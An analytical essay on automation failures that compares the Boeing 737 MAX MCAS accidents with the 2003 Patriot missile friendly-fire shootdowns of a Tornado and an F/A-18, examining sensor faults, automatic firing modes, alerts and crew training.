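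For the next two and a half minutes the crew held the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both men pulled, but dropped when only one did. The first officer tried to trim by hand and said it was not working. The right-hand airspeed reading, which was reliable, had been 332 knots when they cut the power. It soon passed the aircraft's limit of 340 knots and then settled between 360 and 375.

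At 05:42:47 the captain asked what the master caution had been. The first officer answered that it was anti-ice, and the captain added "Left Alpha Vane", alpha being another name for the AOA. The crew had identified the right component four minutes after the failure, but the message was about the vane's heater and did not indicate that the angle reading was wrong.

The captain then said that they were not getting enough pitch, and the voice recorder picked up a click like the cutout switches being turned back on. The crew made two short nose-up inputs, and five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the trim from 2.3 to 1.0. The pull on the column fell from 100 pounds to 78 as the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below. The force then rose to a calculated 110 pounds in the bureau's summary, or 180 in its detailed chronology, but the dive continued. At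 the end, the aircraft was flying at about 500 knots with its nose more than 40 degrees down.

### Why the Ethiopian sensor failed

Investigators agree that the left reading was false but disagree about what made a working sensor jump by some 60 degrees in about a second. The Ethiopian bureau attributes the jump to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production. NTSB (2023) attributes it to an impact, most likely with a bird, that broke off the vane. Key.Aero reported that US and French investigators questioned the Ethiopian findings within days of publication, on this and other points.

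The Ethiopian bureau bases its argument partly on the aircraft's history. Faults began on 3 December 2018, eighteen days after delivery, when the altitude and vertical-speed displays fluctuated for two seconds after take-off. Over the following week, pilots reported two more altitude disturbances and an uncommanded roll with the autopilot on. In the days before the crash, a power outlet in the cockpit was dead, and the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground, shut itself down. The bureau points out that a bird strike cannot explain any of these faults.

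That is true, but these faults do not explain the sensor failure well either. The erratic readings of 3 December appeared on both pilots' displays, whereas a bad left vane should have affected only one. Pilots reported no recurrence of the December problems after the engineers' checks. None of the log entries mentions a wrong AOA, and a dead power outlet has little apparent connection to an AOA sensor. The bureau's best argument for taking the history seriously is that intermittent faults are hard to catch, as Lion Air's engineers had found with their old sensor.

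The bureau also relies on the anti-ice warning, which it takes to mean that the sensor's heater lost power. The warning light comes on three to five seconds after the heater stops drawing current. It came on at 05:38:48, so the current must have stopped between 05:38:43 and 05:38:45. The AOA readings diverged at 05:38:44, so whatever stopped the heater probably also corrupted the reading.

But the monitor only detects that current has stopped flowing, so it cannot distinguish a heater without power from one that is missing. The heater is inside the vane, and if a bird tore off the vane, the heater would have gone with it. A counterweight inside the sensor balances the vane. Without the vane, the counterweight could swing the shaft to a new angle, which both resolvers would measure accurately.

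An electrical fault could have caused the false readings, but a broken vane explains all the evidence with one event. Losing heat does not turn a vane, and the air data unit keeps using a sensor whose heater has failed, so an electrical fault would have had to stop the heater and falsify the angle at the same moment. The false signal would also have had to pass the air data unit's checks, which reject a resolver output of zero volts, an abnormal signal strength or an angle beyond the vane's mechanical stops. The fault would have had to affect the other resolver too, because the column shaker uses it and also responded.

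The NTSB's account therefore looks more likely, though the evidence is stronger for the loss of the vane than for a bird strike. In the bureau's narrative of the cockpit recording, neither pilot mentions a bird or an impact. The dispute matters for whether Boeing delivered a defective aircraft, but it makes little difference to what happened next. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian statement of probable cause, which attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS "due to erroneous AOA input", whatever made that input wrong.

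### One false trigger, three flights

On all three flights, the left angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor read far too high, the captain's control column shook, the two sets of instruments showed different values, and MCAS activated once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. None of the crews had a working alert for differing AOA readings or a manual that described MCAS, though by the time of the Ethiopian flight, the Lion Air crash had prompted warnings about repeated nose-down trim.

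| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the vanes | about 21° | about 21° | 59°, falling to about 49° |
| When it began | before take-off | before take-off | just after lift-off |
| MCAS commands | repeated, in two spells | 27 | 4, of which 3 moved the stabilizer |
| Power to the trim motor | cut, restored, cut again | never cut | cut for two and a half minutes, then restored |
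| Outcome | landed at Jakarta | crashed after about 11 minutes | crashed after about 5 minutes |

The size of the sensor error does not explain the different outcomes, since it was the same on both Lion Air flights. Pilot experience does not explain them in any simple way either. The Lion Air first officer had more than 5,000 flight hours. The Ethiopian first officer had 361, yet he suggested using the switches that the crew of the 28 October flight had used to save it.

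The two crashes differ more clearly in speed and trim setting. In the early minutes of Lion Air 610, the first officer's display showed 318 knots, and the captain then kept the trim near its take-off setting through a minute and a half of MCAS movement. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for only about 21 seconds in all, but most of that movement came in the first two commands, and the crew had reversed slightly less than half of it when they cut power to the electric trim. The aircraft then kept accelerating with the trim at 2.3, and by the time of the last MCAS command, five seconds of movement were enough to put it into a dive.

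## How Patriot came to fire on allied aircraft

MCAS compared one angle with a threshold. Patriot's software had the harder task of identifying from radar echoes what kind of object was in the air and whether it was attacking. The detailed criteria are secret, but public sources describe the steps well enough to show where each could go wrong.

### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out pulses and times the echoes. When successive echoes fit the movement of a single object, the software joins them into a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and direction. Because the software infers tracks from echoes, misleading echoes can cause it to produce a track where there is no object.

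The software then classifies the track by comparing the object's flight profile, such as its speed and angle of descent, with stored descriptions of different threats. If the profile fits a ballistic missile, the display also shows an estimated launch point and impact point.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes how a Patriot crew works. Riggs accompanied a Patriot battalion in Kuwait as a reporter for a Texas television station. In the battery's control station, an officer sits on the right and an assistant on the left. The assistant uses a joystick to "hook" a track, which starts the process of telling friend from foe. The battery then sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

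A missing reply is weak evidence about an aircraft's identity. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that reported "too many points of failure" and too few positively identified aircraft in earlier exercises and tests in the region. A crew that gets no reply can look for other evidence. Lecture slides about Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list the track's flight history and reports from AWACS, the US radar aircraft, "if functioning". Such reports reach a battery only if the data links work, and the Defense Science Board thought that a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.

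If the track still counts as a threat, a person or the system has to decide whether to fire. The MIT slides call semi-automatic mode "management by consent" and automatic mode "management by exception".

Hawley describes a sequence in which the radar and software detect and classify an object, then people add outside information and apply the rules of engagement before the decision to fire. In automatic mode, people can still take these steps, but the system can launch before they finish.

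### A firing mode from nuclear missile defense

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the system's developers had adapted the automatic mode's algorithms from Safeguard, which the US deployed briefly in the 1970s as its first operational defense against ballistic missiles. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computers ran most of what followed.

Hawley considers this a reasonable design for Safeguard, which was meant to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Little friendly traffic would have been there to hit by mistake, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than missing a warhead. Patriot operates in the lower atmosphere, where its radar picks up friendly aircraft as well as missiles, and where ambiguous tracks are much more likely.

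Hawley calls the automatic mode that Patriot inherited "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", by which he means that the crew could switch it on or off but had few ways to influence what the software did while it was on. The software could have been designed to pause until the crew confirmed the classification of an unusual track, or to fire on some kinds of track without asking but require consent for others. Patriot seems to have had a limited form of the second option, since Hawley writes of batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could choose the mode by type of threat. Once a crew had chosen automatic mode for a type of threat, however, the software ran those engagements.

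Hawley also calls the algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. He had worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984, and the results were evidence against using automatic mode on ordinary aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the mode at all. Patriot had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and because some Cold War situations might have required it.

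Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley accepts that they had to, because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complicated for people to take each step themselves. He also mentions anecdotal reports from that war of near misses with friendly aircraft, which people attributed to mistaken classification in automatic mode.

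By 2003, a Patriot crew could choose between a mode too slow for ballistic missiles and an automatic mode too crude for airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had argued against heavy use of automatic mode for years, and his account of its origin rests on one engineer's answer. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar judgment about the result. It described the largely automatic protocol as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to the war in Iraq, where nearly everything in the air was friendly.

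### The Tornado

ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, it had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was at 17,938 feet when the Patriot interceptor hit it, killing both crew members instantly.

The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. Because the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defense, and the Ministry of Defence confirms that they followed them.

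The RAF board of inquiry named eight contributory factors.

| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They covered missiles from around the world and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement | They were not robust enough to stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system |
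| Autonomous operation of the battery | The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace |
| The battery's IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The procedures for returning aircraft ignored the positions of the batteries and the likely reach of their missiles |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew flying without IFF was misleading |

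"Autonomous" in this list means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, and has nothing to do with software. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links. The board thought that a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a transponder that wasn't working.

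The missing equipment may also explain why the battery lacked Mode 1 codes. The board believed that the lack of a direct link to headquarters could have made the codes harder to get. If so, one late shipment deprived the crew of both outside information about the track and a second way to identify it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT master's thesis, points out that the battery had only one source of identification left, Mode 4, and that it failed. McCarthy derives a safety requirement for an alternative method when the main one fails.

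Mode 1 might not have helped much, because if the Tornado's transponder had lost power, as the board thought likely, it may have been unable to answer in either mode. The board said only that the missing codes increased the probability of the accident. The loss of the link to headquarters seems more serious, since information from there did not depend on the Tornado's equipment working.

The fault in the Tornado could have been present for hours. Ground crew checked its Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. The navigator checked the switches at the proper moments, but a transponder can fail to transmit even when its switches are set correctly, and certain power failures triggered no cockpit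 warning.

The crew could have followed a procedure for returning to base without IFF, but only if they knew their IFF wasn't working. According to Riggs, another Patriot battery heard soon after the loss that the two dead men were at fault, and journalists reported that they had failed to turn the IFF on. The board considered this and concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either by accident or on purpose.

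Accounts also differ on how the aircraft was flying. MDAA, a US group that campaigns for missile defense, describes a sharp descent, "much steeper than a normal landing". This makes the software's mistake easier to understand and shifts some of the responsibility to the way the aircraft was flown. The British board, which had the aircraft's data recorder, found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to the base. Both accounts may be true if the published approach was itself steep, in which case the coalition had told its pilots to fly a path that its own missile batteries could mistake for an attack.

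US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated and blamed the misidentification on the failure of the Tornado's transponder. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also cited the transponder failure, but as one of eight factors. The British explanation is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail and an air defense system has to allow for that. When the Tornado's failed, the classification criteria were too wide, the battery had no other source of information, and the rules permitted a shot.

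### The F-16

The F-16 that damaged a Patriot radar on 24 March was on its way to a mission near Baghdad, according to *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident* (Dewitte, 2003). The radar had locked on to the jet, which means it was following that one aircraft closely, as it would before a launch. The American jet hit the radar with an anti-radiation missile. A Patriot crew had mistaken a Tornado for such a missile the day before.

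The public record is vague about why the pilot took the battery for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board says only that the attacked battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reports that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, and suggests that the pilot probably knew a ground radar was targeting him. A pilot targeted over enemy territory has good reason to assume that the radar is hostile and little time to check. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that he was looking for Iraqi air defenses, which would have made that assumption even more natural.

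But allied pilots also knew that Patriots were locking on to them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, drawing on a history of the air war by Benjamin Lambeth, describes crews who had to release chaff (strips that confuse radar), maneuver hard and call AWACS to get a Patriot to break its lock. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes an F-16 pilot who said of the damaged radar, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." His remark shows that some American pilots had come to regard Patriot as a danger to themselves. But he may not have been the pilot who fired on the radar, and the remark does not show that the pilot who fired knew whose radar it was.

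It is also unclear why the radar locked on. StrategyPage claims, without giving a source, that the battery's crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. The other accounts of the incident do not support this. If it is true, nobody was at the consoles to notice that the aircraft was friendly, and the F-16 may have escaped a launch only by firing first. The lack of injuries is weak evidence that the crew had taken cover, because the radar stood apart from the rest of the battery.

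In this incident, unlike the two shootdowns, a person decided to fire, apparently with no software classifying the target for him. But he and the crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position. Both had a warning that they were under attack and no quick way to learn that the supposed attacker was on their side.

### False missiles before the F/A-18

The first two incidents involved real objects that someone misidentified. In the weeks before the invasion, Patriot crews' displays had also shown missiles that nobody had launched.

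Riggs saw some of these cases. At Camp Virginia in Kuwait, soldiers in the battalion's operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. On other occasions the symbol did not correspond to any aircraft, and the Army called these tracks "spurious". Riggs estimates there were hundreds of false missile tracks.

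Officers and soldiers said they had seen nothing like the false tracks before they operated in Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports on the problem and said they went to higher command. Raytheon's trainer with the battalion could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for training, so the soldiers had to work out for themselves how to tell a false missile from a real one. An internal Army report, which Fort Bliss posted on its website by mistake, shows that a battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks before the invasion. The Army had not told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about this.

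After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told the batteries to keep their launchers at standby, where they could not fire until someone returned them to ready. The system could therefore stay in automatic mode, keeping the speed needed against a real ballistic missile, but a false track could not cause a launch by itself. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged.

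### The night of 2 April

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. The jets were near Karbala, where the US 3rd Infantry Division was advancing on Baghdad and where intelligence officers had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads.

The sequence below combines Hawley's account of the launch with Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

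1. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its battalion's command center.
2. The command center designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target, together with the unit it was defending.
4. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
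5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

Patriot launched two interceptors. White's father, Dennis, later said Navy officials had told him that his son radioed that he saw two launches, which appeared as white flashes in his night-vision equipment. White tried to evade the interceptors, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

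The second battery's report seemed to confirm the first, and Central Command found that the two reports made the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". A second radar is normally a good check on a suspicious track, but the command center had already labeled this track as a missile when the second report arrived, and both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. If both were subject to the same fault, their agreement was weak evidence that a missile existed.

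Sources told Riggs that the track also looked more credible than the false ones the soldiers had learned to distrust. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it. It had a launch point in Iraq, and its predicted impact point was the position of Echo Battery, which fired the interceptors. The crew could have checked another display page to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked.

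About 100 miles to the south, a different crew, Alpha Battery, came close to shooting down the second F/A-18. The battery's display first showed the jet as an unknown object, then as a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, Riggs reports, but they had more time than Echo, waited to examine the flight data, and did not fire. The jet returned to its ship.

Some of the apparent disagreement over who decided to fire comes from press reports. The Washington Post wrote that the command center "ordered that two missiles be launched", which would make the launch a human decision. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC report, quotes Central Command's own summary as saying that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two interceptors were launched. Riggs's sources likewise describe an order to bring the launchers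 up to "operate", which set off an automatic launch.

The two accounts still differ over what the officer intended. Central Command's summary says that the staff had to launch a missile quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. Hawley says that the tactical director meant only to prepare, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Hawley studied the incidents for the Army and describes the order in more detail, so his version deserves some weight. The summary also says that someone violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but not which procedures or how. This could refer to an order that had a greater effect than the officer intended, but it could also refer to other mistakes.

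### How standby became a trigger

Putting the launchers on standby added a condition for firing, but that condition had two meanings, depending on a setting at another location. Standby had seemed a sensible precaution because an extra condition should make an accidental launch less likely. The table shows what happens when the software has classified a track as a missile and decided to engage it.

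| Mode of the battery | Launchers at standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

With the launchers at standby, semi-automatic and automatic batteries behave the same way, because neither can fire. An officer at the command center who forgot which mode the batteries were in would see nothing in their behavior to remind him. The difference appears only when the launchers are ordered to ready, because an automatic battery can then fire without the further human decision that a semi-automatic one requires.

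The situation was roughly like that of a driver who holds a car still with the brake while pressing the accelerator. The car is as still as it would be with the engine idling, so a passenger who doesn't know about the accelerator may ask the driver to release the brake to get ready to leave, and the car will jump forward.

The commanders' "second look" therefore had to take place before anyone gave the order to go to ready. But the order sounded like an early step that could be taken while people were still looking. If Hawley is right, the tactical director intended to save time by preparing the launchers first and then deciding whether to fire. He could have done this in semi-automatic mode. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, preparing the launchers amounted to deciding to fire, and the wording of the order didn't make this clear.

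If Echo's launchers had been at ready in automatic mode all along, the system would presumably have fired as soon as the track qualified, without waiting for an order. Standby delayed that launch, and it may have prevented others in the days between the two losses, when false tracks were still appearing. The precaution failed because standby gave protection only until someone took a threat seriously, which a convincing false track was likely to make someone do.

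The change also affected what triggered a launch. In automatic mode with the launchers at ready, the software's classification set off the launch. After the change, the classification could already be in place when a person gave the order, and the order then set off a launch that the classification had in effect already determined. Neither was enough by itself. This makes it hard to say whether a machine's error or a human one brought down the F/A-18, and it is partly why the official summary and Hawley's account can describe the same few seconds so differently.

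It would have been safer to keep the batteries in semi-automatic mode with the launchers at ready, so that the crew could prepare everything and then wait for explicit authorization to fire. This would have slowed the response to a real ballistic missile, and automatic mode was used to avoid that delay. The commanders tried to keep the speed of automatic mode while adding a human check, but Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing design gave them few places to put one. They used the launchers' status, a control meant for getting equipment ready, and it was a poor substitute for a decision about whether to fire.

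### Where the false missile came from

The accounts differ most over what the radars were tracking. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track, and the interceptor's seeker, a small onboard radar, then found White's jet. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and turns on its seeker only as it gets close. Hawley concludes that the jet was in the wrong place at the wrong time.

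He does not explain how the interference worked, but basic physics shows how interference can make a radar report a moving object that does not exist. A radar calculates distance from the time between a pulse and its echo. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 kilometers per second, and the pulse travels out and back, so an echo that arrives after one millisecond indicates an object 150 kilometers away. If the receiver picks up another radar's pulse and treats it as an echo of its own, the calculated distance is meaningless.

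A single stray pulse would not make a track. But if two radars send pulses at slightly different intervals, the stray pulses can arrive a little earlier each time, and the false object seems to approach. A shift of about 6.7 microseconds per second makes it appear to move at one kilometer per second, roughly three times the speed of sound. Riggs gives the same speed as the upper end for the Iraqi missiles that Patriot crews expected. Real radars have protections against this, and it is not publicly known whether those protections failed in this way in 2003.

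According to Central Command's summary, the batteries instead detected White's aircraft and mistook it for a missile, which implies a real object with the wrong label, as with the Tornado. The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain how anyone could confuse a plane's radar profile with that of a much faster missile. But some of what Riggs heard supports Central Command's account. On Alpha's display, the track of the second F/A-18 changed from an unknown object to a missile. The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once, which Riggs's sources believed were friendly aircraft.

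John Pike, the director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, who found the Army's internal report, gave Riggs an explanation somewhere in between. He thought that each radar was reporting a separate track and that the amount of data caused the computer to make errors. This has some support from the Defense Science Board, which found that US air defense systems lacked the means to match tracks from different sensors. A system that cannot match two tracks of one aircraft will show two objects. But duplication alone should produce an extra aircraft, and Pike did not say why the extra object would look like a ballistic missile.

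Riggs also spoke to Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had testified to Congress about Patriot's performance in 1991. Riggs quotes him as saying that the Army's Patriot organization had a long history of failing to fix or acknowledge problems. That may help explain why crews still had false tracks in April after reporting them in February, but it does not identify their cause.

The disagreement affects whether a crew could have caught the error by checking the track's speed. If the software mislabeled a real jet, the measured speed should have exposed the mistake, and Alpha's officers did avoid a launch by checking the flight data. But a track created by interference could have had a convincing speed.

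Hawley's explanation also requires that the phantom missile happened to lead the interceptor close enough to a real aircraft for the seeker to detect the aircraft. That could happen in busy airspace, but it would be less surprising if the aircraft had helped cause the false track. For example, a pulse from one Patriot radar might bounce off a jet and reach another Patriot's receiver, which would then place a false object in the same direction as the jet. This conjecture would reconcile most of the accounts, since the missile would be false but a real aircraft would have helped produce it. It would not explain the tracks that appeared with no aircraft nearby.

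The missing evidence may be in documents that the government has not released. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes an Army Inspector General's investigation, an Air Force investigation of the friendly-fire incidents and an "Additional Assessment of F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident" from March 2004. The Board's published summary does not include their findings. Central Command released only a summary of its inquiry, more than 20 months after White's death.

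Even the secret files may not contain an answer. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in Echo's battalion was working that night. Soldiers had complained to his team before the war that the recorders kept breaking down and that spares were hard to get.

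## What the crews were told and shown

The Patriot crews in Iraq knew that their system could classify a track and fire on it automatically, but the Army had not trained them on the system's known classification errors. The great majority of 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the Lion Air crash.

### Taking MCAS out of the manual

Boeing at first told Southwest Airlines about MCAS. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who later became the 737's chief technical pilot, and a colleague gave the airline a 75-page presentation on training for the new aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), two slides explained that MCAS automatically moved the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack passed a threshold, that it worked near a stall and not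 in normal flight, and that the trim wheel would move a little. This was a fair account of Boeing's design at the time. Southwest did not pass the information on to its pilots.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved the revision that let MCAS act in ordinary slow flight. A few hours later, on 30 March, Forkner asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA agreed to the deletion.

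His second claim was already out of date, but he may not have known. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence either way on whether anyone had told him about the revision. Two senior managers said he should have heard about it but were not certain he had. The timing alone therefore does not settle whether Boeing deliberately concealed MCAS from the FAA.

Boeing kept the manual short mainly to avoid simulator training. A new automatic function in the manual could have led a regulator to ask whether pilots should practice with it. Without simulator sessions, training had to stay at "Level B", and the approved computer course took about two hours. In 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million per aircraft if its pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. In February 2015 the chief technical pilot warned colleagues that a simulator requirement would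 be "unrecoverable" for some airlines because there were too few MAX simulators.

Pilots can learn only so much, and a manual that described every software function would make the important ones harder to find. This was a reasonable argument for leaving MCAS out, provided that MCAS acted only in maneuvers airline pilots never fly and that its failure looked like a problem they already knew how to handle. The March 2016 revision undermined the first condition, and the second was doubtful too.

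Pilots were familiar with a runaway stabilizer, in which the trim motor keeps driving the stabilizer towards one end of its travel. MCAS instead moved it in short bursts, and pilots could interrupt each one with their trim switches. On Lion Air 610 the captain's switches responded every time he pressed them, which gave him some reason to think the trim system was working normally.

A description of MCAS would probably have helped that crew most in deciding how to set the flaps. When they extended the flaps again, the long nose-down commands stopped for almost three minutes. A pilot who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps up could have understood why and left the flaps extended.

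### An alert that depended on an optional dial

The MAX was supposed to show pilots the words AOA DISAGREE on the flight display when the readings from its two AOA vanes differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made this alert standard on the 737 NG in 2006 at a customer's request and carried it over to the MAX. It also sold an AOA indicator, a small dial showing the angle itself, as an option. Fewer than a fifth of the MAX aircraft it delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

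A repair to a different fault disabled the alert on the other aircraft. In 2014, Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, had debated whether the alert should depend on the dial and decided that it should not. The versions Collins delivered in early 2015 followed this decision. In May, Boeing reported that AOA DISAGREE could appear alongside a flag indicating that an AOA input was invalid. The two messages should never have appeared together, because comparing a valid reading with an invalid one is meaningless.

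Collins fixed this by making the software check that the dial was displayed before it showed the alert. On an aircraft without the dial, the check always failed, so the alert never appeared. Boeing retested the software, found the original problem gone, and accepted the fix in July 2015, apparently without noticing the side effect.

Boeing discovered the missing alert during tests in August 2017, three months after the MAX had entered service. Its reviewers concluded that the omission did not reduce safety and postponed the repair until 2020, when they expected to introduce another version of the aircraft. In October 2017 one employee argued for a bulletin so that pilots would "know what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a more routine notice to the airlines, which Boeing drafted but never sent. *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*, published by the House Committee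 on Transportation and Infrastructure, shows that the delay was still causing trouble after the committee had finished its investigation.

By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX aircraft in service lacked a working AOA Disagree alert. Yet the manual Boeing supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described and pictured the alert. This was worse than leaving it out, because a pilot who believes the alert works can take its absence as evidence that the two angle-of-attack vanes agree.

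Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety. Boeing considered it supplementary information that did not call for any particular action by the crew. But KNKT concluded that the alert's absence had significantly reduced the Lion Air crew's awareness of their situation.

On the Ethiopian flight, a working alert should have appeared about ten seconds after the vanes diverged, more than a minute before the first MCAS command. It would have drawn the pilots' attention to the relevant part of the aircraft. But they would still have needed to know that a wrong AOA reading could move the stabilizer, so the alert would have been much more useful alongside a description of MCAS.

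The AOA DISAGREE alert would probably have been more useful to maintenance engineers than to pilots. After the flight of 28 October, the engineer in Jakarta worked on the symptoms that the crew had logged. If the crew had also logged the alert, he would have had a good reason to examine the sensor that his colleagues had just installed.

### One bad sensor, many warnings

The crews had plenty of other warnings. The table shows how one vane that read too high could produce them.

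| What the pilots saw or felt | How the false reading caused it |
|---|---|
| One control column shook | The stall-warning computer on that side calculated that the wing was close to a stall |
| The minimum-speed bar rose on one display | The same computer calculated too high a minimum speed |
| IAS DISAGREE (indicated airspeed) | The air data unit used the false AOA to correct the airspeed on one side |
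| ALT DISAGREE (altitude) | The unit made the same kind of error with the altitude |
| FEEL DIFF PRESS | A system that stiffens the column at a high AOA had been running for more than 30 seconds |
| The autopilot disconnected | On the Ethiopian flight, it followed the false minimum speed and failed to climb |
| The column became heavier to pull | MCAS had moved the stabilizer nose-down |

None of these warnings indicated the cause, because each came from equipment that used the AOA data and showed only what had gone wrong with that equipment's own output. The function that should have compared the two vanes was not working. There was also no light to show that MCAS was running. Boeing had considered adding one and rejected the idea.

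The warnings also suggested different responses. A shaking column warns of an approaching stall, and pilots usually respond by lowering the nose. Disagreeing airspeeds suggest that the stall warning itself may be false, and the appropriate response is the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The heavy column and the turning trim wheels suggested a stabilizer problem, but a crew busy with the first two problems could easily leave that one for later.

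The NTSB, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had considered what pilots would do if MCAS activated by mistake, but that neither its safety assessment nor its simulator tests covered the other alerts that the same sensor failure would produce. Boeing's test pilots therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the airline crews did.

Surprise may have made the diagnosis even harder. A 2016 doctoral dissertation at the University of North Dakota concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. Surprise is probably only part of the explanation, because on the Ethiopian flight the column had been shaking for about 76 seconds when MCAS first acted. The initial shock might have worn off by then, although the sudden change in trim could have startled the pilots again.

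### The bulletin after Lion Air

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin for the flight crew manual about nose-down trim caused by a wrong angle-of-attack (AOA) reading. The FAA issued an emergency directive with a similar warning the next day.

Boeing told pilots that the trim system could move the stabilizer nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their trim switches, but it might restart five seconds after they released them. The cycle would continue until they used both cutout switches. The bulletin listed the signs in the table above, difficulty engaging the autopilot, and the AOA DISAGREE alert, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Pilots could learn from this wording that the alert depended on the option, but not that the dependence was a defect.

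The bulletin accurately described how MCAS behaved after a sensor failure, and it contained most of what a pilot would need to recognize the problem. But Boeing did not name MCAS in it. Boeing called the problem "an AOA failure condition" and referred crews to existing procedures, so pilots could read the bulletin without realizing that the MAX had a function its predecessor lacked.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also criticized Boeing for not warning that several alerts might come at once and confuse the crew. This is a little harsh, since Boeing did write that pilots might see "some or all" of the signs. But it did not discuss how hard it would be for pilots to pick out the trim problem while the other alerts were distracting them.

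In January 2019 Boeing proposed "Level A" training on MCAS, the lowest level, which consists of reading. This can teach a pilot what MCAS does, but it gives no practice in recognizing an erroneous activation while the control column is shaking and the instruments disagree.

### What a Patriot crew saw

The MAX pilots saw many symptoms of a fault but were not told its cause. Patriot's display had almost the opposite problem, because it gave the crew that shot down the Tornado a diagnosis but little indication of how the software had reached it. In the fire-suppression example, the guard's panel would show the word FIRE but not how much smoke the detector had measured.

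The symbol did not show the crew how closely the track matched an anti-radiation missile, or that the criteria covered missile types Iraq was not known to have.

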